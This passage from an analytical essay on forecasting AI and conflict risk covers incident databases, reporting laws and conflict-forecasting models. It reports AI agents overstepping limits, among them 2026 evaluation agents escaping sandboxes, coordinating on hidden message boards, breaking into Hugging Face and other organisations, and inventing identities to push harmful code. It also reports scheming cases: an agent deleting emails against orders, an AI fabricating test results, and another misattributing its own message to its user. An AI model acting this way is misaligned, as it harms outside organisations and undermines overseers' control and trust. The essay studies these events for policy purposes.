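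Part of the explanation must be that a scraped bumper is recorded in a collision report but not in a newspaper. A news-based record might track deaths and serious injuries better than collisions in general. That would make it more useful for assessing damage than for early warning, which depends on noticing smaller problems first.

The mileage figures make it possible to check whether risk per mile is rising, which the number of incidents alone cannot show. Between December 2020 and November 2024, the number of incidents in the database stayed roughly flat while incidents per million miles appeared to fall. Abraham and colleagues conclude that the growth in driving, not worsening safety, explains the number of incidents. The fall was small enough to be chance (p = 0.274), so the safer conclusion is that there is no sign of rising risk per mile.

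### Deepfakes and the missing denominator

No authority records how many deepfakes people make, so Abraham and colleagues had to use a substitute. They counted the stars that users had given eight leading deepfake tools on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and halved each star's weight every 24 months. They also adjusted for worldwide Google searches for "deepfake". They applied these adjustments to 296 incidents recorded between March 2017 and September 2025.

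The raw number of incidents stayed near zero through 2022 and surged in 2023. The adjusted series rose about a year earlier, in March 2022, and stayed high for the remaining 43 months. The basic pattern held when the researchers changed how fast the stars lost weight and how readily the algorithm detected a shift.

This result doesn't show that anyone could have had a year's warning, because the algorithm located the shift using the whole series, including the surge. In the spring of 2022, it would have had only a few months of data after the break, with hardly any incidents in them. The adjusted series also depends heavily on the use of GitHub stars as a substitute for exposure. Stars measure programmers' interest in a tool, which may have little to do with how many people use it for fraud.

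Even a correct diagnosis helps only if someone can act on it. After one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in 2018, Uber immediately suspended its self-driving operations, and regulators knew which company to investigate. By contrast, programmers had copied deepfake tools thousands of times before any authority took responsibility for dealing with them. The most advanced AI systems are more like the cars because a handful of companies run them, but that changes once anyone can download a similar model for free.

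### What expert panels can still do

Abraham and colleagues conclude that a statistical model can't reliably determine the phase from a news-based database alone. They think a panel of experts could do better by combining the database with what its members know about the technology and where people use it.

They demonstrate this with the self-driving record. They removed incidents involving Teslas, which have a human supervisor, and found that nearly all the rest came from California. They assumed that no company would knowingly make its cars more dangerous, so the overall risk would depend mainly on miles driven. They identified three turning points from the individual reports: Waymo's first incident in February 2016, Cruise's expansion in 2022, and Cruise's withdrawal after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in October 2023.

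This is plausible, but the exercise is a weak test. The researchers already knew how the industry had developed and had analysed the official collision reports. A fair test would give a panel only the information available at the time and score its judgements later. The researchers also say the exercise identified changes in how widely companies used the cars, not in how dangerous the cars were. Changes in danger may matter more for AI agents. A new model can do things its predecessor could not, so the risk per run could jump suddenly even if no company meant to make its product less safe.

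Panels would also have to be careful about what they announce. A blog post on the AI Incident Database's website described deepfake fraud as a normal business model, and four days later *The Guardian* reported this as the finding of a study.

### What companies must report

The Californian crash data are useful because companies have to supply them. Abraham and colleagues want a similar requirement for AI in general, and propose extending the EU's reporting duty to every type of incident, with deadlines from 24 hours to 15 days depending on severity. Companies that voluntarily report near misses might receive legal protection or credit from regulators. Sidhu and colleagues note that other dangerous industries routinely collect reports of near misses, but that no widely adopted system does so for AI.

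Companies couldn't rely on software alone to find incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative-AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. Wider reporting would also create more work for the authorities, who might miss an important report among thousands of trivial ones.

Current laws are much narrower than this proposal.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
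|---|---|---|---|
| Reportable event | "Serious incident" | "Critical safety incident" | "Critical safety incident", with the same definition |
| Near misses | Not covered | Only some cases of deception by a model | Only some cases of deception by a model |
| Deadline | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
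| Status in December 2026 | Duties for high-risk systems postponed | In force | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

The EU AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The EU has a separate code of practice for general-purpose models, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the code's reporting deadlines depend on the severity of the incident.

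California and New York regulate the developers of the most powerful models. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and three of them require actual harm. One is death or injury caused by someone stealing or tampering with a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Another is death or injury caused by a model after its developer loses control of it. The third is harm resulting from a "catastrophic risk", defined as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of destroying over $1 billion of property, in a single incident.

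The fourth kind, the exception, covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. It doesn't apply if this happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. An agent that found a stray password and deleted a company's customer records would probably not qualify under any of the four, since it didn't injure or deceive anyone.

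Earlier drafts covered more near misses. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) explains that legislators responded to opponents by limiting certain categories to incidents that result in harm. An earlier text from the New York State Senate covered several kinds of event if they gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". New York replaced this wording with California's definition in the final act, which the governor signed on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

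California said that the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 did not meet the threshold in SB 53's narrower wording (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI has since asked the state to cover models in training and evaluation, including conduct that *could* compromise another company's confidential data (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). That would make some near misses reportable.

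New York has the stricter timetable. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), the 72 hours begin when a developer knows enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, so it can't delay its report until an investigation is complete.

Neither California nor New York requires incident reports to include the number of agent runs or hours of use, the kind of figure that made the crash data informative. In the text of SB 53 published by Counsel Stack, a report gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the developer was using the model internally. New York requires the same information. Large developers must also send confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. These might mention near misses, but the law doesn't require a count.

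*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman et al., 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later policy, and argues that California still has to ensure that government receives enough information about serious incidents. The state's first annual summary is due on 1 January 2027. If it covers a full year and contains no incidents, a true rate of up to three a year would still be plausible, even if developers had reported every incident.

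### Whether near misses share causes with catastrophes

Near misses could ease the shortage of events only if they are related to the disasters people want to prevent. Abraham and colleagues suggest that every serious incident "may have antecedents in lower severity incidents", but they don't test this.

The idea is most convincing where only luck or a final safeguard separates the two outcomes. An agent that finds a working password and reads the customer records has got past the same defences as one that deletes them. Removing the password would prevent both, and a company that heard about the read could act before a deletion.

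But most AI incidents are nothing like this. Companies might report 1,000 near misses in one year, of which 950 are ordinary mistakes, such as bad medical advice that a doctor caught, and 50 involve agents exceeding their permissions. The next year they might report 600 ordinary mistakes and 100 cases of agents exceeding their permissions. A regulator who followed only the total would relax because it had fallen by 30%, even though the number of incidents most relevant to loss of control had doubled.

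Some routes to catastrophe might also produce few near misses that anyone notices. If a model learned to hide its misbehaviour from monitors, the number of reports could fall as the danger grew. Narayanan and Kapoor expect trouble to become visible while it is still minor, which depends on such concealment being uncommon. But a company that starts looking harder will report more near misses even if its systems are getting safer. A change in the count is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many cases the monitors miss.

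### The data that would settle the question

Researchers can estimate how many cases go unseen if two teams search the same activity independently. Suppose a company's monitors find 60 episodes in a sample of agent logs and outside auditors find 40, with 24 on both lists. The monitors found 24 of the auditors' 40 episodes, or 60%. If they also found 60% of all episodes, the true total is about 100. Together the two teams found 76, which leaves about 24 that neither saw. The estimate will be too low if both teams tend to miss the same well-hidden cases, so auditors should also plant known breaches and check how many the monitors detect.

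Companies would also have to report exposure, preferably broken down by what the agents could do. A million runs that summarise documents are little help in estimating the risk from a thousand runs with access to a bank's payment system. Each report would need the date of the event, separate from the date of discovery, and a description of its causes in terms that every company uses the same way.

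To study AI-driven instability, researchers would have to look for AI's influence in places that stayed peaceful as well as in places that turned violent. If they looked for AI-generated rumours only where riots had broken out, they would not learn how often similar rumours were not followed by riots.

Incident records could show whether near misses give any warning of serious incidents, though they would not supply a base rate for human extinction. Researchers could use one year's near misses to forecast which companies and which types of agent will have serious incidents the next year, and publish those forecasts in advance. They could then compare the accuracy of these forecasts with that of forecasts based on exposure alone. After about a hundred serious incidents, they would have a reasonable idea of which method was better. If near misses added nothing, collecting them might still help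 engineers fix faults, but regulators would have to look elsewhere for early warning.

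## Whether the recent past predicts the near future

In countries that are already violent, conflict forecasters get most of their accuracy from the last few months of fighting. If 100 people died in May, a guess of about 100 for June will usually come closer than one based on the country's income, population or form of government. Statisticians call this approach autoregression, which means predicting a quantity from its own earlier values. Its simplest form is

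y_t = ρ·y_(t−1) + ε_t

where y_t is this month's value, ρ is the share of last month's value that carries over, and ε_t is a shock that nobody could predict. If ρ is 0.8, then 100 deaths in May give a forecast of 80 for June and 64 for July. The persistence baseline is the special case in which ρ is 1.

### What other data add to past violence

Chadefaux and Schincariol (2025), in *Endogenous conflict and the limits of predictive optimization*, measured how much a forecaster gains by adding other data. They took UCDP's monthly death counts for about 50 countries, each with deaths in at least 50 months. They forecast each country's deaths with a random forest, an algorithm that averages the predictions of many decision trees.

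They ran the algorithm with three sets of inputs. The first contained only past violence: the deaths in each of the previous six months and the total for the past year. The second added structural data: GDP per person, population, ethnic diversity and a score for how democratic the country was. The third kept the structural data but dropped the six monthly figures.

They trained the models on data up to December 2017 and forecast each month of 2018 one month ahead, always using the true death counts for earlier months. They then retrained the models with the 2018 data, forecast 2019, and continued in this way to the end of 2024.

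| Inputs | Average error | Compared with past violence alone |
|---|---|---|
| Past violence | 0.572 | |
| Past violence and structural data | 0.571 | 0.2% lower |
| Structural data without the monthly figures | 0.742 | 30% higher |

The errors are on a logarithmic scale. If the scale uses natural logarithms, an error of 0.57 means a typical forecast was wrong by a factor of about 1.8. Adding the structural data made so little difference that the change could easily be due to chance, and it slightly worsened the average percentage error. Forecasts three and six months ahead had similar results.

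The model in the bottom row was only partly structural, because its most important input was the total deaths of the past year. A model with no information about past violence would presumably have done even worse.

Structural data help so little because they change slowly. A country's GDP figure is usually the same in March as in April, so it can't show which month will be bloodier. Fighting, however, tends to cause more fighting. An attack provokes a reprisal, or an army pauses to resupply and then attacks again. Chadefaux and Schincariol found that violence often comes in bursts of two to five months. *What can we Learn from Predictive Modeling?* (2016) reports a similar result for conflicts between states. The best model used only conflict data, and adding other variables usually made its predictions worse.

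Chadefaux and Schincariol accept that more detailed data, such as monthly food prices, might predict better than the coarse indicators they tested. They would judge any new input by whether it improves on a forecast from past violence alone.

### HydraNet and the no-change forecast

Forecasters may be able to predict more from past violence than they do now. They usually summarise it in a few hand-made measures, such as the time since the last killing. *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (von der Maase, 2025) argues that these measures lose much of the useful information, and introduces HydraNet, a neural network that learns patterns directly from the raw death counts.

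HydraNet treats the map of each month's violence as an image. Each grid cell is a pixel, and three colour channels hold deaths from fighting that involves a government, from fighting between other armed groups, and from attacks on civilians. The network goes through the images in order, starting in January 1990, and then predicts the next one. It uses that prediction as input to predict the following month, and repeats this until it has forecast 36 months.

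Von der Maase tested HydraNet on Africa in 2016–2018 and compared it with a no-change forecast and with the 2020 version of VIEWS, which also uses data on protests, geography, economies and political institutions. The main measure was average precision. To calculate it, a researcher ranks all the cells by forecast risk, works down the list, and averages the precision at each violent cell. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one about 0.005. The table also gives the Brier score, which is the average squared error, so lower is better.

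| | No change | VIEWS (2020) | HydraNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average precision: state-based | 0.13 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
| Average precision: non-state | 0.04 | 0.047 | 0.134 |
| Average precision: against civilians | 0.06 | 0.138 | 0.162 |
| Brier score: state-based | 0.007 | 0.005 | 0.009 |
| Brier score: non-state | 0.042 | 0.002 | 0.004 |
| Brier score: against civilians | 0.006 | 0.003 | 0.007 |

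HydraNet has the best average precision for all three types of violence, although it uses none of VIEWS's economic or political data. But VIEWS has the best Brier scores, and the no-change forecast has better Brier scores than HydraNet for two of the three types. Its score for the third, 0.042, is probably a misprint, because it was 0.005 when von der Maase included the Middle East. The correct score might match HydraNet's.

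The no-change forecast does well on the Brier score because violence is rare. If 0.5% of cells are violent, a forecast of no violence anywhere would score 0.005, better than HydraNet's score for state-based conflict. That forecast would be useless to an aid agency deciding where to store food. The agency needs a good ranking of the most dangerous places. Average precision measures how good such a ranking is, and von der Maase designed HydraNet to produce a good one.

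HydraNet also uses a different algorithm from VIEWS, so the comparison doesn't prove that structural data are worthless. Testing that would require adding the structural data to HydraNet and checking whether its forecasts improved.

The past also becomes less informative the further ahead a forecaster looks. HydraNet's average precision for state-based violence fell from about 0.6 at the start of the 36-month test to below 0.25 by the end.

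### The outbreaks these models miss

Like the persistence baseline, a model built only on past violence misses new wars. If a country has had no conflict deaths in the past year, every input to Chadefaux and Schincariol's simplest model is zero, so it would give the same forecast for Switzerland as for a peaceful country whose army was about to split.

Their test could not show how much this matters because it included only countries with a long record of violence. They acknowledge that the results may not apply to onsets, and suggest combining past violence with structural data there, though they also note that structural models have a poor record of predicting first outbreaks. The newspaper data Mueller used are another possible source of warning.

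Once people start dying, however, a model based on past violence responds within a month, while the GDP figures may not change for a year. A government that missed the outbreak could still get a warning of escalation. The AI equivalent would be a forecast that rises after the first few cases of agents breaking into other companies' systems. It would help if the break-ins continued for weeks, but not if a single episode did most of its damage in a few hours.

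### No change or continued growth

War deaths have no steady upward trend, so a forecast of no change is a sensible starting point. With AI, a forecaster might prefer the trend baseline, because use of the technology has grown so quickly. If a count grows by a factor of g each month, the two forecasts for h months ahead are:

- persistence baseline: latest count
- trend baseline: latest count × g^h

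If growth continues, the persistence baseline will be too low by a factor of g^h. If growth stops, the trend baseline will be too high by the same factor.

Few public records of AI misbehaviour are long enough to compare one period with the next. One is in *Scheming in the wild* (2026), by Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. They searched the social network X for evidence of scheming, which they define as an AI system covertly pursuing goals that its users or developers did not intend.

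The researchers collected 3.4 million posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 that mentioned AI together with a problem or a strong reaction, and that contained an image or a link to a shared chat. A cheap language model removed the clearly irrelevant ones, which left 183,420. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored these from 0 to 9 for evidence of scheming or related behaviour, such as disobeying an instruction. 895 posts scored 5 or higher, and merging duplicates left 698 incidents. To check the scoring, two human reviewers rated 52 posts. Claude's scores matched the human consensus slightly better than the reviewers' scores matched each other.

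In one case an agent deleted or archived hundreds of emails while its user repeatedly told it to stop. In another, Claude wrote a message authorising the launch of a website, launched the site, and then said the message had come from the user. Both are loss-of-control episodes, but other incidents fit the definition less well, such as one in which an AI invented the results of a financial test it had never run.

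The researchers found 65 incidents in the first month and 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold increase. Posts that passed the first screening, a rough measure of how much people were discussing scheming, rose 1.7-fold. The two months began 120 days apart, so incidents doubled about every 120 × ln 2 / ln 4.9 = 52 days, or 1.7 months. If discussion grew only because people were posting more, dividing out that growth leaves a 2.9-fold increase in incidents and a doubling time of about 2.6 months.

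Someone who forecast no change from the first month would have predicted 65 incidents for the last month, 80% too low. If growth was steady, the same method would have been about a third too low even one month ahead.

The researchers can't say why the number rose. Several new coding models came out during those months, as did OpenClaw, a popular program for running AI agents. Exposure may well have risen as a result, but the search doesn't measure it. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, the lowest score that counted, so many more cases could qualify if people began to post slightly clearer screenshots, even with no change in how AI systems behaved.

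### What happened after March

By March, the trend baseline would have looked like the better choice. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience has continued to count incidents through its Loss of Control Observatory, which the UK's AI Security Institute funds. The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026) reports that cases almost doubled from June to July, to more than 300. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), gives the exact numbers as 158 in June and 306 in July.

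The table compares them with two forecasts that someone could have made in mid-March. In the persistence baseline, incidents continue at February and March's rate of 10 a day, and in the trend baseline, they keep doubling every 52 days.

| | June 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence baseline | 300 | 310 |
| Trend baseline | 1,300 | 2,000 |
| Recorded incidents | 158 | 306 |

The trend baseline's forecast for July was more than six times the actual count. Chance variation in the original counts can't explain this error, because allowing for it would still give a July forecast of roughly 1,500 to 2,800, assuming that incidents were independent. The persistence baseline was almost exactly right for July, but its forecast for June was nearly twice the actual count.

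All this assumes the observatory counted incidents the same way throughout. If it changed its search terms or its threshold after March, the difference could come from that change.

July's count was nearly double June's but no higher than in February and March, and June may have been unusually quiet. IT之家 reports a total of 1,664 incidents for 2026. If that total runs to the end of July, January to May averaged 240 a month, and much of July's increase was a return to normal. A forecaster who saw only June and July could easily have extrapolated the increase and predicted 600 for August.

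News about a rise in incidents can also be counted as an incident. OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) is an entry in an automated incident monitor, which classified news about the July figures as a separate incident.

Posts on X may also have little to do with what happens inside AI companies. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites an Axios report from September that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour. A forecast of public posts could be accurate and still miss a sharp rise in such episodes.

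### When a trend forecast breaks

Measures of what AI can do don't depend on what people choose to post, but their trends can break too. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published in November 2026, OpenAI estimated how often its agents complete research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The agents' success rate without help rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. A forecast made in March that assumed no change would have predicted half the October rate.

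It is less clear what to predict next, because many trends fit two figures perfectly. Every seven months, the share could keep doubling or keep rising by 23 percentage points. Or the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure), which rose from 0.30 to 0.85, could keep growing at the same rate.

| If this continues | May 2027 | December 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| The share doubles every seven months | 92% | 184% |
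| The share rises 23 points every seven months | 69% | 92% |
| The odds grow 2.85-fold every seven months | 71% | 87% |

The doubling trend must end by about June 2027, because agents can't complete more than 100% of their tasks. The other two trends give similar forecasts throughout 2027, so it would take years to learn which was right.

The measure could also level off while agents kept improving. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. If staff gave agents harder work as they improved, the average could stay the same or fall.

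Growth in incident counts can slow when most of the likely users have adopted a product, or when a company fixes the fault behind many of the reports. Counts can also rise faster than the trend. A trend baseline at the end of 2022 would have missed the 2023 surge in deepfake incidents.

A forecaster can compromise by assuming that growth will gradually fade. If the monthly growth rate (on a logarithmic scale) had halved every month after March, the forecast for July would have been about 450 incidents. This is about half too high, but much closer than the trend baseline. However, a good rate of fading is easy to choose once the outcome is known. A regulator would do better to publish both baselines every month and record which comes closer. Until one is clearly more accurate, the range between them is a fair guide to the uncertainty, though June's count would have fallen outside it.

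The number of incidents is also a poor guide to how bad the next one will be. Only one of the 698 incidents scored 8 and none scored 9. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that most of the harm was minor or easy to reverse, partly because today's agents mainly work with code and data, which people can often restore from backups. They warn that the same behaviour would do far more damage if companies gave agents control of financial systems or critical infrastructure.

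This is a problem for the IST warning levels and the continuity hypothesis, which both rely on danger building up step by step. Severity could jump on the day a bank connects an agent to its payment system, even if the agent behaves as it did before. Last month's incidents would contain no sign of the coming jump, but the bank's plans would, and a regulator could ask to see them.

### How AI-driven instability would reach a model

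None of the conflict models described so far includes a direct measure of AI. If AI starts to cause unrest in a country, the forecast can rise only once AI changes something the model already measures or violence begins.

If an AI-generated recording of an election official set off riots, HydraNet's forecast would not change until someone had died. A model that uses news coverage or protest data might respond sooner, but the forecaster might not learn that AI was involved. An aid agency preparing for refugees may not need to know that, but an election authority would, because it could expose the recording as a fake.

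Existing data could even move the forecast the wrong way. If companies use AI to produce more with fewer new employees, GDP per person may rise while many people struggle to find work. Richer countries have had fewer civil wars, so a structural model might forecast a lower risk because of the higher GDP.

### The missing white-collar jobs

Job loss is among the most discussed ways AI could destabilise a country. In November 2026, a report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US found that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than if its pre-pandemic trend had continued. According to Axios's summary, *1m+ missing jobs*, white-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The gap came from reduced hiring rather than layoffs, and the report named AI as a possible cause.

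The figure of 1.5 million assumes that white-collar employment would have stayed on its trend without AI. If employment was on trend in April 2023, 700,000 of the missing jobs are an actual fall and the other 800,000 are growth that never happened. If employment would have grown only half as fast without AI, the gap shrinks to 1.1 million. The fall of 700,000 doesn't depend on the assumed growth rate, so it is the firmer number.

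Some of the evidence does fit AI as a cause. A general recession would probably have hurt the rest of the economy too. Companies that can get more work out of their existing staff might well stop hiring before they dismiss anyone.

But the fall began only five months after ChatGPT's release, when AI could do much less office work than it can now. Interest rates had also risen sharply, and many technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic. These could explain at least the early part of the fall. The case that AI caused the fall would be stronger if the gap were largest in occupations where AI can do most of the work, and if it widened as the models improved.

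The link between missing jobs and unrest is weaker still. These figures don't show that people who couldn't find white-collar work were more likely to protest, let alone use violence. When a factory closes, a thousand people in one town lose their jobs on the same day, and they know whom to blame. A thousand graduates who each fail to find a first job may never meet, and few of them can tell whether AI was the reason. They could still become angry enough to affect politics, but a forecaster would need evidence of that anger as well as the employment figures.

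Even if missing jobs cause unrest, they may not help predict it. Mueller and colleagues note that commodity prices are central to research on the causes of conflict but add little to forecasts of when it will break out. A fall in the price of coffee may raise the risk of violence in a dozen countries that grow it, yet fighting may start in only one.

### Testing whether AI exposure improves forecasts

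Researchers could test whether measures of AI exposure improve forecasts of instability in data the model has not seen. They would first forecast instability with a model built from past unrest and the usual structural data, then add AI exposure, forecast the same months again, and compare the errors. Months in which serious rioting begins would be a better target than deaths alone, because people in a rich country might protest or riot for years without many deaths.

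Here "AI exposure" means how much AI affects a country, rather than the number of agent runs. It is hard to measure well:

- The share of workers in occupations that AI could take over is easy to estimate, but it barely changes from month to month. It would probably add as little to short-term forecasts as GDP did for Chadefaux and Schincariol.
- Actual use of AI changes faster, but it is rising in most countries at once. Researchers would have to look at whether unrest grew more where use grew faster.
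- Counts of AI-generated political material depend on who is looking for it. In a roundup for May to July 2026, an editor at the AI Incident Database (2026) explained that reports about Kosovo's election had prompted a closer search of local coverage. The resulting cluster of cases doesn't show that Kosovo had more of this material than its neighbours.

Wealth could also distort the results. Rich countries tend to use more AI and have fewer wars, so AI might appear to prevent violence unless the basic model already accounted for income.

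Researchers usually test a forecasting model on data they have held back, such as the last available year (Mittermaier 2026, *The role of theory in conflict prediction*). With AI, the last year may be the only one in which exposure was high enough to matter, and holding it back would leave the model almost nothing to learn from. In that case, researchers would have to retrain the model every month and publish its forecasts before the outcomes are known.

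Detecting an effect of AI on unrest would take some time. Suppose serious unrest breaks out in 20 countries a year, and high AI exposure doubles the risk. If half of all countries have high exposure, about 13 of the 20 outbreaks should occur there. But even if AI had no effect, 13 or more would occur there by chance in about one year in eight. After three years, researchers would expect about 40 of 60 outbreaks in the high-exposure half, and 40 or more would occur there by chance less than 1% of the time. A smaller effect would take much longer to detect.

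The researchers should also report the results separately for countries with and without recent violence. If AI exposure improved the forecasts only where people were already fighting, aid agencies could use them to plan for escalation. An improvement in peaceful countries would be far more valuable, because a model based on past violence has almost no information to use there.

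## Whether the trigger can be foreseen

On 17 December 2010 Mohamed Bouazizi, a street vendor in the Tunisian town of Sidi Bouzid, set himself on fire after officials confiscated his goods. Protests spread across the country, more than 300 people died, and President Ben Ali fled on 14 January 2011. Many Tunisian graduates had no work, the president's relatives had grown rich through corruption, and the police were brutal. These problems were well known, but they had existed for years, and the date of the uprising depended on a quarrel between one vendor and a few officials, so knowing about them gave a forecaster no reason to expect an uprising that December.

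Conflict researchers often explain their trouble predicting onsets by saying that conditions show where violence is likely, but a chance event decides when it starts. The usual reply is that triggers are interchangeable, and that if the officials had left Bouazizi alone, some other outrage would have set off the same uprising. Another Tunisian street vendor, Abdesslem Trimech, had set himself on fire in Monastir in March 2010. His death suggests that such triggers were fairly common, but also that one could occur without bringing down the government. When Bouazizi set himself on fire, relatives and neighbours took to the streets the same day, and videos of them soon reached Facebook and Al Jazeera.

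How much one trigger matters depends on how often new ones come along. Suppose a tense country has 12 possible triggers a year, each with a 5% chance of starting an uprising. That makes 0.6 uprisings a year on average, so without the trigger that worked, the uprising would come an average of 20 months later, and by then the government might have reformed. With one possible trigger a year, the average wait would be 20 years, so a single trigger could change the country's history. With 12,000 a year, the average wait would be about 15 hours, so it would hardly matter which trigger came first.

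AI agents look more like the last case. A company may start thousands of runs a day, and if the conditions are bad enough, one will soon go wrong. A forecaster might then predict an incident from the conditions alone. The incidents of summer 2026 are a chance to check this.

### Three organisations, one summer

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents in its training runs started leaving messages for one another on an internal software service on 12 May, although they were supposed to work alone. By 26 May some had reached the internet without permission. A team inside OpenAI noticed at about that time, but the leaders who later handled the security response did not understand what was happening. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. On-call staff traced it to a cybersecurity test and, according to OpenAI's technical report, advised that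 the test could continue. The agents' activity crashed the internal service on 4 July. OpenAI shut it down, repaired it and resumed testing on 7 July.

Agents were back on the internet the next day. Between 11 and 13 July they got into Hugging Face's production systems, looking for answers to their test. In a reconstruction cited by the Institute for Security and Technology, Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions over four and a half days. Hugging Face detected the intrusion largely with its own AI and announced it on 16 July. According to *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company* (Bailey, 2026), Hugging Face took the intruder for an unknown outside attacker, and many experts suspected a foreign government. OpenAI's security monitoring raised its own alert on 19 July, and staff connected it to the intrusion a day later.

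OpenAI's announcement on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its old test records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Four involved the same organisation, so Anthropic counted three incidents, the earliest from April. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed the access. In September Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January, which the first search had missed.

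The incident at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) lasted from 25 to 28 July. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking challenge across seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent invented identities to try to persuade a volunteer to accept harmful code into a public software project, but the volunteer refused. AISI found no resulting harm.

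| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| General kind of failure | Agents broke out of an isolated test | A configuration mistake left a test connected to the internet | Agents misused internet access that testers had given them |
| Longest time before the organisation noticed | 11 days | About seven months | About three days |
| Who noticed | Hugging Face, then OpenAI's security monitoring | Anthropic, when it searched old records | AISI's security team |

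The 11-day delay for OpenAI runs from 8 July. Counting from the first message in May would lengthen the delay for the company's leaders, but not for the team that had seen some of it that month.

### What people knew beforehand

The Institute for Security and Technology reports that in all these incidents, testers had switched off some safety filters, nobody was monitoring the agents in real time, and the agents had some route to the internet. The organisations differed in how much of this they knew.

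AISI knew all of this, because its staff had turned off the filters and provided internet access on purpose to see what the models could do at their most capable. But they did not know that a mistake in the instructions had led some agents to conclude that the task had no permitted solution. *Incident Report* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a diagram from AISI's technical paper in which the agent finds a public software project and apparently mistakes it for part of the exercise. This mix-up seems to have been the trigger. Willison, a software developer, called the attacks "entirely unsurprising" under these conditions. He may be right, but he wrote that on 5 August, when the outcome was already known.

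OpenAI knew that it had reduced the safeguards and that its usual monitors of the models' written reasoning were not running on these tests. It could also have known that some tasks might be impossible, since none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages during the Hugging Face incident. The trigger was a request for help that one stuck agent left on 8 July and other agents found.

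That particular request probably didn't matter much. OpenAI accidentally wiped the agents' messages when it rebuilt the software service, and the agents had a new message board within about a day of the tests resuming. On 9 July two agents separately got past the same barrier. This evidence that triggers are interchangeable is about as strong as an unplanned event can provide. It isn't a clean test, though, because the model behind most of the activity had trained while the first message board existed and may have learned to look for one.

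Anthropic's incidents would have been hard to foresee. Neither the company nor the outside partner that built the tests knew about the open internet connection, and the models had been told in their instructions that there was none. A forecaster working from Anthropic's description of its tests would have put the risk close to zero. The triggers also varied. In one test, a real company had nearly the same name as the fictional target. In another, the target machine shut itself down after 24 hours and the agent went looking for it. In the January incident, the agent accidentally cut off its own access to the target.

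The shared name was part of the test from the start, and four separate runs made the same mistake, so it was not pure bad luck. A condition of the whole test can look like a trigger in a single run, and someone could have found this one by checking the name beforehand.

### Who had seen it coming

Some people had foreseen this kind of event. The Institute for Security and Technology ran exercises in April and June 2025 about a loss of control at a leading AI company, and in February 2026 it published the warning signs it now uses. The exercises were useful preparation, but nobody can score them as forecasts. None of the accounts of the incidents cites an earlier forecast that named a company or a month, or gave a probability.

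By the time AISI ran its tests, nobody needed a forecast to know that this class of incident could happen, because OpenAI had announced four days earlier that agents in a hacking test with reduced safeguards had attacked a real company. AISI says it had judged internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. Anthropic had stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July but did not publish its findings until 30 July, after AISI's incident was over.

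Anthropic's pre-release safety tests gave no warning of its incidents either. Its staff had seen milder versions of the same behaviour, but they had never tested a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of a simulation with signs of the real internet.

The arrival of a new model may be easier to foresee than other triggers. On 20 July OpenAI described a smaller incident in which an unreleased model escaped its test environment and posted on a public website. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) also mentions this incident. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that earlier models had stopped when they met the same obstacle. The new model kept trying and got through a weakness that had been there all along.

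AISI's numbers fit this. Nine of the ten affected runs were among the 43 that used Anthropic's Mythos 5. The tenth was among the 35 that used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and none of the 44 runs with the other five models was affected. A company can't predict which run will go wrong, but it knows the date when it will start testing a new model and can be extra careful then, whereas forecasters had no such date in Tunisia.

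### Why one rate is 1,900 times the other

Anthropic's first review found six affected runs in 141,006, or about 4 in 100,000. AISI found ten in 122, or about 8%. AISI's rate was roughly 1,900 times Anthropic's, though both organisations were testing how well AI models can hack.

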